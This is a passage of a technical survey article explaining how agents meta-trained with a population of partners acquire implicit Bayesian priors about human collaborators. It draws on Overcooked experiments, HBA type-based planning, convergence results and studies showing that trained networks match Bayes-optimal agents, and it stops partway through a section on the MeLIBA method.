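# The implicit priors about people that meta-trained agents absorb

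## Partners, priors and training populations

An artificial agent that will work with people usually trains with stand-ins for them: copies of itself, other trained programs, or models fitted to recordings of people. If the agent has a memory and trains with many different stand-ins, it can learn to adapt to whoever it is working with. Its initial expectations about a new partner come from the mix of stand-ins it trained with. These expectations act as a prior over kinds of people, which nobody writes down because it is learned in training and stored in the weights of a neural network.

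Suppose two cooks in a game share a small kitchen and earn points together for every onion soup they serve. Each soup needs three onions. One cook is an agent that has trained only with fast, consistent partners who carry each onion straight to the pot. The other is a person who has never played before. Two onions are in the pot, and the person is holding the third but keeps stopping and has turned the wrong way. In training, the third onion always arrived within moments, so the agent has already fetched a plate. It is now waiting beside the pot for a soup that hasn't started cooking, and it is blocking the person's way.

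Fetching the plate was the right move with every partner the agent had trained with. The agent therefore probably expected the person to behave like those partners, even before either of them had moved.

The case is invented, but agents and people do differ in pace. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, noticed that a planning program in this game relied on its partner moving optimally, while people played much more slowly. In the human study in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), the experimenters capped how often their agents could act to match the speed of an average human player, which is still faster than a hesitant beginner.

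### Types, priors and best responses

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what has happened so far. A partner is whoever the agent acts with, human or artificial, and a type is one hypothesis about how that partner behaves. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a type as a complete specification, which must give action probabilities for any history of the interaction. "Slow" is not a type because it doesn't give these probabilities, but "waits four timesteps, then carries the nearest onion to the nearest pot" comes closer (a timestep is one tick of the game's clock).

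The prior is the probability the agent gives to each type before it has seen the partner do anything. The posterior is the probability it gives afterwards, and Bayes' rule gets from one to the other:

P(type | behaviour) = P(type) × P(behaviour | type) ÷ P(behaviour)

The divisor is the same for every type and only makes the posteriors add up to one. The support of the prior is the set of types it gives more than zero probability. A best response is the policy that earns the most reward with a given partner, or on average over a given distribution of partners. Before the first move, an agent has no behaviour to weigh, so even an ideal agent can only play a best response to its prior.

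A made-up example shows how much the prior matters. Suppose partners are either quick or slow. At each timestep, a quick partner independently stands still with probability 0.1 and a slow one with probability 0.7, so each still timestep multiplies the odds on "slow" by seven. The agent should fetch the onion itself once "slow" is more likely than not. If its prior is that one partner in 20 is slow, it needs to see two still timesteps. It needs four if the prior is one in a thousand, and eight if it is one in a million. If the prior is zero, no number of still timesteps is enough, because multiplying zero odds by seven leaves them at zero.

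A lopsided prior does little harm to an ideal reasoner if it gives the truth some probability, but no amount of observation will correct a prior that gives the truth zero probability. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, describe the same difficulty for teammates who change their behaviour partway through a task. The agent may be slow to recognise a teammate's new type if it gave that type a low probability, and may never recognise it if the probability was zero.

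Some agents store their prior explicitly, as a list of partner types with a probability for each. A trained neural network usually has no such list, but we can still infer which prior would explain its actions and how much contrary behaviour from partners it takes to change them. A prior inferred this way is called an implicit prior. In the same sense, we say an agent "assumes" quick partners simply if it acts in the way that would work best with quick partners. Whether a given network updates by anything like Bayes' rule has to be tested experimentally.

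### Self-play, conventions and meta-training

The partner population is the set or distribution from which training partners are drawn. The smallest has one member, as in self-play, where an agent trains with copies of itself. The copies can settle on habits that no outsider shares.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 every time. But two agents trained separately have no reason to settle on the same one. If each settles on one of those nine at random, they match one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is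 the only one that stands out.

Choosing the fourth lever is a convention, an arbitrary but consistent way of coordinating, like driving on the left. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) take this definition from the philosopher David Lewis in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, and they distinguish conventions from behaviour that the rules of a task force on everyone. If only one lever gave a reward, every sensible partner would choose it, and an agent could learn equally well from any of them. Conventions, however, vary between partners, and self-play amounts to a prior that puts all its probability on a partner who shares the agent's own conventions.

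An easy check is cross-play, which means training several agents separately and then testing them together. If they score worse than they did with their own copies, each was relying on something that its new partner does not supply. The problem may be a clash of conventions, but it can also be that the new partner leads an agent into situations that never came up in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb, depending on the animal, and Bob sees the bulb and names the animal. Bob can do this just from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses. But if Bob trained with an Alice who only ever pressed the third button, Bob has seen only two bulbs, and nothing in training rewarded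 correct answers to the others. Bob may then fail with an Alice who presses a different button, even though their conventions don't conflict.

One remedy is to train with more partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, write the usual objective for this as an average:

J(π) = E<sub>partner ~ P</sub> [ S(π, partner) ]

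Here S is the expected score when policy π plays with that partner, P is the distribution of partners, which someone has to choose, and training searches for the π that maximises J. An agent without memory can only learn one compromise that does tolerably well across P, while an agent with memory can start with a compromise and then specialise as it observes its partner.

Meta-training teaches an agent to learn new tasks quickly. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two nested loops. The slow outer loop samples many tasks and changes the network's weights so that the agent learns better within each. The inner loop is the learning that happens within a single task. Their example is a robot chef that practises in many kitchens so that it can find its way around a new one quickly. If the robot practises with many cooks instead, the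 task it has to learn is its partner. In the agents most relevant here, the weights stay fixed during the inner loop and only the contents of memory change, which is called in-context adaptation. Beck and colleagues note that meta-training speeds up learning on the sort of task it sampled, but may make learning worse on anything else.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear example of a partner population. In one experiment, partners differ only in how many timesteps they wait between actions when preparing ingredients and when serving soup. Each of the two delays comes from the set 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, which makes 36 possible partners, and each episode uses a new draw. The agent never sees these numbers and trains only to serve soup quickly. If the draws are even, each partner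 has a probability of 1 in 36. A person who waits fifteen timesteps between actions has a probability of zero in this population, but we can't infer from that alone how the trained network would act with them.

### Three research problems

Research on unfamiliar partners goes by several names, which differ mostly in what a designer may assume about those partners.

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build a single agent that can join and help teammates it has never met, a problem they called ad hoc teamwork. Their example is a group of strangers in a foreign park who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who speaks which language. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which applies the idea to agents built on language models, traces it to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005.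 Mirsky and colleagues list the conditions of the problem: the teammates have had no chance to coordinate beforehand, the agent cannot alter how they behave, and everyone shares a common goal, though some may also have private goals. In *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023) contrast this with ordinary multi-agent training, in which one designer trains the whole team and its members meet only each other.

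The test that Stone and colleagues propose specifies part of a prior over teammates. The examiner draws a competent team from a pool of possible teammates, replaces a random member with the new agent, and repeats. The agent may know the pool, but not which teammates it will get. The pool may be infinite and defined by limits on what a teammate can be like, such as a top speed of two metres per second. The problem statement therefore fixes the prior's support, the set of possible teammates, but leaves the agent to work out how likely each one is.

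Hu and colleagues define zero-shot coordination as the problem of getting separately trained agents to coordinate at their first meeting. They imagine several firms whose self-driving cars have to deal with one another in traffic. The firms can agree in advance on a training method, but not on the particular strategies it produces, and the cars get no time to learn about each other on the road. The unknown partner is therefore always an agent whose designer was solving the same problem. Their method, other-play, trains an agent with a copy that sees the game under a random relabelling, so a convention such as choosing "the fourth lever" no longer helps.

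Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) later formalized this setting in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* and proved that other-play is not an optimal solution to it. Other-play can leave several equally good strategies that are incompatible with each other. A tie-breaking rule fixes this, but the problem was supposed to exclude arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal version had missed the original aim.

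Researchers have since used the term more loosely. Zhang and colleagues use it for tests with any unseen partner, including people, while Mirsky and colleagues treat it as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent receives the same reward. The older meaning still matters when a paper reports success at zero-shot coordination, because a beginner in a cooking game has not trained for first meetings. Agents can coordinate well with one another without having learned anything in particular about people.

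Opponent modelling is the narrower task of predicting another agent from its behaviour. Albrecht and Stone describe a model as a function that takes part of the interaction so far and predicts something about the agent, such as its next action, its goal or a style of play like "aggressive". One of the earliest methods, fictitious play, dates from 1951 and uses the frequencies of the other player's past moves as the forecast. The term "opponent modelling" comes from chess and other competitive games, but many researchers still use it when the "opponent" is a teammate. An ad hoc teammate must also decide how to act on its prediction.

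### The Overcooked kitchen

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from the kitchen in the opening case, which Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 timesteps, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving hatch. Each delivery earns them a shared reward of 20 points. At each timestep a cook can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with whatever it is facing. Two cooks cannot stand on the same square. Human players move with the arrow keys and interact with the space bar, according to the instructions reproduced in *CooT* (2025).

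The five original layouts test different assumptions. In Cramped Room, the cooks mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a side of the kitchen that suits one part of the job better. Coordination Ring is a loop, so the cooks need to agree whether to move clockwise or anticlockwise, and the choice is purely a convention. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it, which works only if the partner is there to pick them up.

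Some researchers have criticized the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use Overcooked, and nearly all of them study new partners in a kitchen the agent already knows. Gessler and colleagues object that both cooks can see everything, so they have little need to communicate. Their own version hides some of the information.

The game is useful because it penalizes wrong assumptions about the partner, which competitive games often fail to do. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the standard approach is to plan for the worst the opponent could do. In a small example from Carroll and colleagues, the agent goes right, expecting 3 points because a perfect opponent would hold it to 3. The opponent blunders and the agent gets 7, so it scores higher despite being wrong about the opponent. In their cooperative example,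 the agent goes left because a perfect partner would then pick the outcome worth 8 to both of them. The partner blunders, and both get 1, the worst result available.

Albrecht and Stone point out that a player who knows an opponent's weaknesses can do better than worst-case play allows. An agent that assumes every opponent plays perfectly therefore wins less than it could, though it keeps its guaranteed minimum. An agent that cooperates with a person has no such guarantee. Carroll and colleagues describe a kitchen in which a finished soup is near the person and a half-filled pot is near the agent. Given the layout, the best plan is for the person to turn back and fetch an onion while the agent serves the soup. An agent that expects the person to follow this plan goes to get a dish. But the person, who is standing next to the dishes and can see that a soup is ready, reaches for one too, and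 nobody brings the onion for the second pot.

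## Agents that state their prior over partner types

A prior is easiest to study when someone has written it down. In Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), a designer gives the agent a list of partner types and a probability for each. The agent revises these probabilities as it watches its partner and uses them to plan its moves.

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) builds HBA from two older ideas. The first comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 modelled games with missing information by giving every player a private type, drawn from a distribution that all the players know. The assumption that players know the distribution was controversial at the time, according to *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015), and HBA drops it. The agent doesn't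 know the real types or how common they are, so it uses its designer's guesses. The second idea is Richard Bellman's equation, which values an action by its immediate payoff plus the best payoff that can follow from it.

### From a list of types to an action

In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

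Suppose the agent's list has two types. One always cooperates, and the other plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's last action. After each round, the agent updates the posterior, P(type | history), by Bayes' rule, multiplying each type's prior by the probabilities that type assigns to the partner's actions so far.

Next, the agent works out the value V of each action *a* that it could take. It considers every action *b* that the partner might take at the same time, and weights each by how likely the types make it:

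V(*a*) = Σ<sub>types</sub> P(type | history) × Σ<sub>*b*</sub> P(*b* | history, type) × ( payoff(*a*, *b*) + value of the best next action )

The agent takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random. In principle the calculation runs to the end of the game, but the computation required grows exponentially with depth, so in practice it often stops after a fixed number of rounds, called the planning horizon.

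With a horizon of one round, the agent in this example defects whatever its prior, because both types will cooperate and defecting earns 5 points instead of 3. With two rounds, its first move depends on the prior. Cooperating and then defecting earns 8 points with either type. Defecting twice earns 10 with the partner who always cooperates but only 6 with tit for tat, so the agent opens by cooperating if it considers tit for tat more likely than not. If the partner in fact always cooperates, the agent may never find out, because both types answer cooperation with cooperation and the posterior stays equal to the prior. The agent then keeps earning 3 points a round when it could earn 5 by defecting.

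An agent that plans over a whole game of 20 rounds would test its partner, for example by defecting once and then cooperating while it watches the reply. With tit for tat, this loses one point (5 + 0 instead of 3 + 3), and with the other type it gains 36 points over the game. The test is worth making unless the agent is more than 97% sure that its partner plays tit for tat. Albrecht and colleagues point out that HBA needs no separate instruction to explore, since its planning takes into account what each action could reveal. This holds only if the partner's true type is on the agent's list.

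Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tried the method at the Royal Society's 2012 Summer Science Exhibition, where 186 visitors played the Prisoner's Dilemma. The list had five types: the two above, a variant of tit for tat that looks back two rounds, and an "optimistic" and a "pessimistic" player, whose choices depend on how often the agent has returned their cooperation. Each type had the same prior probability. The list shows what the agent assumes about people. For example, it includes no type that always defects.

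Each visitor played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against a rival program that learned the other player's habits from scratch. The two programs earned about the same. But in over 28% of games, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the rival. Another 241 visitors played Rock-Paper-Scissors, where HBA won 54% of the time and the rival won 44%.

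The experimenters expected people to switch between simple strategies, and HBA's posteriors suggested that people did so about every five rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This is weak evidence because the posteriors covered only the five listed types. A visitor who steadily used one strategy that wasn't on the list might have looked like someone who kept switching.

### Ten priors in 78 games

Mirsky and colleagues note that uniform priors, like the one at the exhibition, are common in this field. These priors would be safe if a few observations were enough to override the agent's initial beliefs. In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2015), Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy tested whether a few observations are enough.

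The study used a standard set of 78 games with two players and two actions each. Each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4 and receives the rank as its payoff. In 21 games, both players like the same outcome best. In the other 57, they prefer different outcomes, so they have to compromise.

HBA always had ten types on its list, nine of them generated by a program and the tenth the partner's true type. The researchers generated types in three ways:

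- Leaders, followers and triggers all aim for a fixed sequence of joint actions. If the agent departs from it, a leader punishes the agent, a follower resumes from a random point in the sequence, and a trigger switches for good to the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff.
- Decision trees, bred by a process that imitates evolution, look at the agent's last three actions and give a fixed reply.
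- Small neural networks, bred in a similar way, look at the last two rounds and give a probability for each action.

There were also three kinds of partner. The first was a randomly generated type, which played for 100 rounds. The second used fictitious play, and the third used a version of it that keeps separate frequencies for each outcome of the previous round. The second and third played for 10,000 rounds, in the 48 games where they had no action that was best regardless of what HBA did. HBA played every game ten times with each partner, using each of ten priors.

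| Prior | How it distributes probability over the ten types |
|---|---|
| Uniform | Equally |
| Random | Almost entirely over a random half of the types |
| Utility | Towards types with which the agent can earn most |
| Stackelberg | Towards types that earn most themselves when the agent plays its best response |
| Welfare, Fairness | Towards types with the highest sum (Welfare) or product (Fairness) of the two players' payoffs |
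| Four "LP" priors | So as to minimise the worst expected loss from planning for the wrong type, on each of the four measures above |

The Utility, Stackelberg, Welfare and Fairness priors raise expected payoffs over the first five rounds to the tenth power, which exaggerates the differences. If the agent can expect 20 points from one type and 15 from another, the Utility prior makes the first about 18 times as likely.

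HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and in most cases within 20. But the choice of prior affected its long-run payoffs with every class of types, partners and games. The differences were small, though many were statistically significant. In the three examples that Albrecht and colleagues plot in the main paper, the average payoffs under all ten priors stay within a band of 0.18 points or less, on a scale from 1 to 4.

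The researchers trace the lasting effect to the first few moves. Different priors can lead HBA to open differently, and the partner adapts to the opening. The effect is clearest with a trigger: if the agent considers triggers unlikely and departs from the sequence in the first round, the partner will never go back to it, even if the agent soon learns exactly whom it is playing with. A fictitious player reacts less extremely, but its forecasts also draw on a record that begins with the agent's first moves, so those moves still affect it after the agent corrects its belief.

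The priors also shifted payoffs in consistent directions. The Utility prior tended to raise the agent's own payoffs, while the Stackelberg prior tended to raise the partner's, along with the sum and product of the two. The Random prior did not differ consistently from the Uniform one, so concentrating probability on fewer types does not by itself explain the gains. The prior also could not change the partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that it works like optimism. Under the Utility prior, the agent starts by playing as if its partner were a type it can do well with. If the partner is such a type, the agent benefits from the start, and if not, it soon learns the true type and adjusts. Optimism probably did little harm here because the true type was always among those the agent considered.

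Planning further ahead can make the prior matter less. An agent that looks far enough ahead can recognise that its opening went badly and steer the partner towards a better outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single round of cooperation is enough to make a tit-for-tat partner cooperate again.

But a longer horizon can also make the prior matter more, so planning further ahead does not reliably correct for a poor prior. If two types differ only in what they will do several rounds from now, a short-sighted agent opens in the same way whatever its prior. An agent that plans far enough ahead to account for the difference chooses its opening based on its prior, as in the earlier example when the horizon grew from one round to two. The researchers compared horizons of one, three and five rounds. With longer horizons, the prior's influence shrank, for example, with leader, follower and trigger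 types against a fictitious player in games without conflict, and grew with neural-network types against a random type in games with conflict.

### When beliefs converge on the truth

*Belief and Truth* sets out when observation is certain to correct the agent's beliefs. Its main result extends a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer. If the partner keeps one type throughout, that type is on the list, and every listed type has a prior above zero, then HBA's predictions of future play converge to the true probabilities, though the theorem doesn't establish how long this takes.

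An agent can predict its partner perfectly without being sure of the partner's type. In one of the article's examples, two types of partner both return cooperation, but if the agent defects, either may start to defect forever, one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. If the partner does so at the agent's first defection, the odds on the second type rise fivefold and then stay fixed, because the two types behave identically from then on. The agent remains unsure which type it faces, but in this case the doubt does no harm.

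The guarantee no longer holds if the partner switches types. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and a coin toss before each round decides the partner's type. Once the partner has played both actions, one of them has probability zero under each type. Multiplying the probabilities across rounds then gives zero for both types, so the posterior is undefined.

One remedy is to add the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them, so that no single surprise can rule out a type. In the coin-toss example, this rule correctly settles on half and half. But it can go wrong with a partner who never changes. Suppose the partner always plays A, and the list contains that type and another that plays A or B at random. Each round adds 1 to the score of the true type and 0.5 to the other, so the posterior settles at two thirds and one third, although the partner is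 never the second type. Albrecht and colleagues prove that adding gives the right answer if, in the long run, the types act without randomness and no two choose the same action. They also give a version for several partners whose types depend on each other, which needs the same conditions and much more computation.

Neither rule suits people well. A type's behaviour can change during the game, so someone who gradually learns to play can still count as a single type. But this works only if the designer has listed a type that learns in the same way. The rule that adds probabilities can handle sudden switches, but people are rarely as consistent, or as different from one another, as its guarantee requires.

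### When wrong types do no harm

If the true type isn't on the list, the agent's beliefs can't be correct, but the agent may still complete its task. In another example from *Belief and Truth*, the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent's task is to choose the same side as the partner once. The agent's list contains a type that always goes right and a type that repeats left, right, right. Each type matches the partner's moves only about half the time. Yet the agent finishes by the second move, because it expects "right" on that move under either type, and the partner does go right.

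Now suppose the list contains only a type that alternates the other way, starting with right. The agent always expects to succeed, but it chooses the wrong side every time and never finishes. Albrecht and colleagues call a list "critical" if it can trap the agent like this, so that it keeps expecting its actions to complete the task when different ones are needed.

To find out when a wrong list is harmless, they compare the agent with an ideal version that always knows its partners' types. Agents are rewarded only for finishing. If the list is not critical and the agent takes only actions that have a real chance of leading to completion, it has some chance of finishing whenever the ideal agent does. If it also enters only situations that the ideal agent might enter, it is certain to finish whenever the ideal agent is certain to. If it takes only actions that the ideal agent might take, and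 speed doesn't matter, the two finish with the same probability.

The strongest guarantee is that the agent is as likely as the ideal agent to finish within any given number of steps. This holds if both agents move between equivalent situations with the same probabilities, a relation called probabilistic bisimulation.

None of these conditions requires any type on the list to be correct. A wrong belief about a partner does harm only if it changes the agent's actions in a way that matters for the task. However, the proofs cover only finishing a task, not earning the highest payoff. Checking the conditions in advance also requires knowing the partners' true types, which a designer preparing an agent for strangers does not know.

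Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found in simulation that a wrong list of partner types can still be useful. Three players had to collect eight pieces of food on a grid, some of which needed several players to lift. HBA's list had four types, all able to see the whole grid. Its actual partners could see only part of the grid or were learning programs, and some changed type at random. HBA still completed 83% of the tasks, against 73% to 75% for three other algorithms, and was more than twice as efficient. One reason was that the learning programs came to behave much like two of the listed types. Six people who played the same games completed every task, and the best of them was more efficient than a version of HBA that had the correct types.

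### Who writes the list

The method relies on a designer to supply the types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy wrote theirs by hand for the exhibition and acknowledge that this is cumbersome in complex tasks. A longer list also slows the agent down, because it computes every type's prediction at every step. Programs can generate types from the rules of a game, as in the study of 78 games, or learn them from recorded behaviour. Mirsky and colleagues describe one project that took its types from many students' submissions for an assignment. Someone also has to decide how likely each type is, a choice that *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) calls "often neglected".

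Researchers still build agents of this kind. *RecBayes* (2025) presents a neural network that identifies which of several known teams it has joined, even when it cannot see its teammates' actions. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a probability for each skill in a library and updates those probabilities as it observes its teammate.

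The method also assumes that the partner's true type is on the list. In *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2014), Albrecht and Ramamoorthy accept that an expert's list may be only partly correct, but their convergence results require it to include the true types. The posterior can't reveal that they are missing, because it always divides 100% of the probability among the listed types. A posterior of 99% for one type means only that the others fit worse, so checking whether that type is right takes a separate statistical test. If an agent in the soup kitchen has a list of experienced cooks, it will treat a hesitant beginner as whichever of them the beginner most resembles. But its designer can at least read the list and notice that it includes no beginners.

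## How meta-training turns a partner population into a prior

A meta-trained agent has no list of types for its designer to read. It has met many partners in training, and how often it met each kind serves the same purpose as the probabilities in HBA. A small example shows how this can happen without anyone programming Bayes' rule.

In each round, a partner chooses goal A or goal B. The agent chooses at the same time and earns a point if the two choices match. Type L partners choose A with probability 0.8 and type R partners with probability 0.2, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. At the start of each training episode, a program selects a type L partner with probability 0.9 and a type R partner otherwise. The agent doesn't observe the partner's type.

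Out of 1,000 episodes, about 900 have a type L partner and 100 have a type R partner. The partner opens with B in about 180 of the type L episodes and 80 of the type R episodes. After one B, the partner is therefore still more likely to be type L, so the agent should choose A again. The partner opens with two Bs in 36 of the type L episodes and 64 of the type R episodes. After two Bs, the partner is type R 64% of the time, so the agent should switch to B.

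Counting the episodes that remain gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with a prior of 10% on type R. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the training data as "implicitly filtered" by Bayes' rule. An agent that just learns which action earns the most reward after two Bs is learning from episodes that already contain the partner types in the proportions Bayes' rule gives.

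The same calculation is quicker with odds. Type R is four times as likely as type L to choose B, so each B multiplies the odds on type R by four, and each A divides them by four. The agent should choose B once the odds pass 1. The table shows the odds after an unbroken run of Bs, for three training mixes.

| Type L to type R in training | At the start | After one B | Two Bs | Three Bs | Four Bs | Agent switches after |
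|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | One B |
| 90 to 10 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.78 | 7.11 | 28.4 | Two Bs |
| 99 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 2.59 | Four Bs |

A type R partner also chooses A now and then, and each A cancels out a B. With such a partner, the agent therefore takes an average of 1.7 rounds to switch for the first time if it trained on the even mix, 3.3 rounds with the 90-to-10 mix and 6.7 rounds with the 99-to-1 mix. Waiting for four Bs earns the slowest agent the highest average reward when only one partner in 100 is type R, but it lowers the reward in the episodes with type R.

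### Why the best policy is Bayesian

The general argument starts from the usual training objective, the average score over partners drawn from the population. Written out in full, it is:

J(π) = Σ<sub>k</sub> P(k) × Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | k, π) × R(h)

Here k is a partner, P(k) is how often training picks that partner, h is the complete record of an episode, and R(h) is the total reward in that episode.

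The probability of a record is a product of many factors, one for each thing that happened. Some are the probabilities of the agent's own actions. These depend only on what the agent has seen, because it doesn't know k, so they are the same for every partner. The others are the probabilities of the partner's actions, which do depend on k. (Any randomness in the game itself works like the agent's factors, as long as it doesn't depend on the partner.)

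Now stop partway through an episode, after some history h, and consider all the training episodes that began in exactly this way. The share of them that have partner k is:

P(k | h) = P(k) × P(partner's actions in h | k) ÷ (the same product, added up over all partners)

The agent's own factors have cancelled out. What remains is Bayes' rule, with the sampling frequency P(k) as the prior.

The agent can't tell these episodes apart, so it has to act the same way in all of them. Its best choice is the action that earns the most on average across them. Applying this rule backwards from the last move of the episode gives the formula for V(*a*) that HBA uses to plan, with training frequencies in place of the designer's guesses. A policy that follows this formula at every history is called Bayes-optimal, and no other policy has a higher J. Like HBA, it will test a partner if the expected gain from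 what it learns is larger than the reward lost by testing. The trained network doesn't have to calculate any of this during play, because training has already adjusted its weights towards the Bayes-optimal policy.

The argument covers only histories that can occur in training. Other histories contribute nothing to J, so the objective doesn't favour any particular response to them.

For forecasting, the proof is even shorter. Suppose a network's loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what then happened. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) compare its expected loss with that of the Bayesian forecast, which averages the forecasts of all the possible sources, weighted by how often training samples them. The network's expected loss is never lower, and it is equal only if the two forecasts are identical, so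 the Bayesian forecaster is the only best one.

When an agent only chooses actions, several priors can lead to the same best policy. In the example, an agent switches after two Bs if its prior odds on type R are anywhere between 1 in 16 and 1 in 4. An observer who sees this can conclude only that the agent acts as if between 6% and 20% of partners were type R. To measure the implicit prior more precisely, the observer would need to vary the payoffs or ask the agent for forecasts.

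The agent's prior depends on how often it actually trained with each kind of partner. If a designer makes the agent practise more often with partners it does badly with, those partners also become more probable under its prior. Ortega and colleagues suggest this kind of reweighting as a way to make agents more cautious.

### What the agent has to remember

An agent can act on its posterior without storing a probability for each type. In the example, it only needs to remember how many more Bs than As it has seen. The sequences B, B, A and A, B, B lead to the same odds, so the agent can treat them alike. A summary that keeps everything relevant to the future, as this difference does, is called a sufficient statistic.

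Ortega and colleagues looked for such a summary in a small recurrent network, which updates its memory after each observation. They trained it to predict the flips of coins whose biases were all equally common. The best estimate of the probability of heads is then (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2), so the network needs to track only those two counts. The researchers plotted the contents of its memory in two dimensions and judged by eye that the points formed a grid much like the one the theory predicts, with a separate place for each pair of counts.

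Genewein and colleagues also prove that a forecaster without memory, however large, cannot in general match the Bayesian one. In the example with the 90-to-10 mix, the best an agent without memory can do is always choose A, which earns an average of 0.74 points a round. An agent that always knows its partner's type averages 0.8.

### Comparing trained networks with exact solutions

The proofs describe the best possible policy, but training may not find it. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten, a recurrent network predicts the next observation, such as a coin flip. In the other four, it repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs (a two-armed bandit). Each episode lasts 20 steps and has a new hidden bias or pair of payoffs. These tasks have no partner, but the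 hidden quantity plays the same role as a partner's type.

Three of the tasks use coins and differ only in which biases are common. If all biases are equally common, the optimal first forecast for heads is 50%, and five heads in a row raise it to 86%. In another version, most coins favour tails, so the optimal forecast starts at 17% and reaches only 55% after five heads in a row. A network that does well in both versions must have learned a different prior in each.

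Mikulik and colleagues gave the trained networks and the exact Bayesian agents the same observations and found that the two made virtually indistinguishable forecasts. In the bandit tasks, several policies can be equally good, so the researchers compared rewards instead, which also matched closely. Ten networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training, but all came to behave like the Bayesian agent.

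The researchers then tested whether the networks also work like Bayesian agents internally. They trained a separate network to translate the memory state of one agent into that of the other, and checked whether the second agent would produce the same output from the translated state. Translating from the trained network to the Bayesian agent worked well. The other direction was less reliable, probably because the trained network stores details it doesn't need. For example, it may have different states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the Bayesian agent has a single state for both, so the translator can't tell which of the two states to produce.

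The match between memory states is weaker evidence than the match in outputs. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks often had states that translated well, probably because a large random network keeps an almost complete record of its inputs.

Mikulik and colleagues also tested networks that saw only a window of recent steps. These did much worse when the window was short. When it was as long as the episode, they almost caught up in some tasks but not in others. The researchers caution that in harder problems the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not reach it.

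Unlike the coins in these tasks, people change. Genewein and colleagues used coins whose bias jumps at unannounced moments, like a partner who suddenly switches types. HBA's standard guarantee doesn't hold for such partners, but a meta-trained network can learn to expect switches if its training includes them. On sequences of 256 flips, the best networks of almost every kind came close to the exact Bayesian algorithm for the pattern of jumps they had trained on.

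The researchers then tested the networks on jumps that followed a different pattern. Networks trained on one of the original patterns had learned its prior closely enough to make errors about as large as those of the exact algorithm that wrongly assumes the jumps still follow that pattern. Networks trained on another pattern did slightly better than the exact algorithm for that pattern, and those that had learned their training pattern best seemed to do worst.

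### MeLIBA: learning beliefs about partners

*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to partners. Its method, MeLIBA, maximises expected reward over partners drawn from a chosen distribution, which the paper calls the prior. The partners may react to earlier events in an episode, but they carry nothing over to the next one.

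An ordinary recurrent agent has to learn from rewards alone that its partners differ and what to remember about them. MeLIBA divides this work between two networks. A belief network reads the history and describes the partner with a few numbers. Some represent the partner's fixed "character", such as a preference for goal A. Others represent its "mental state", such as a count of how often the agent has recently cooperated, which can change at every step. The network gives a best estimate and an uncertainty for each number.

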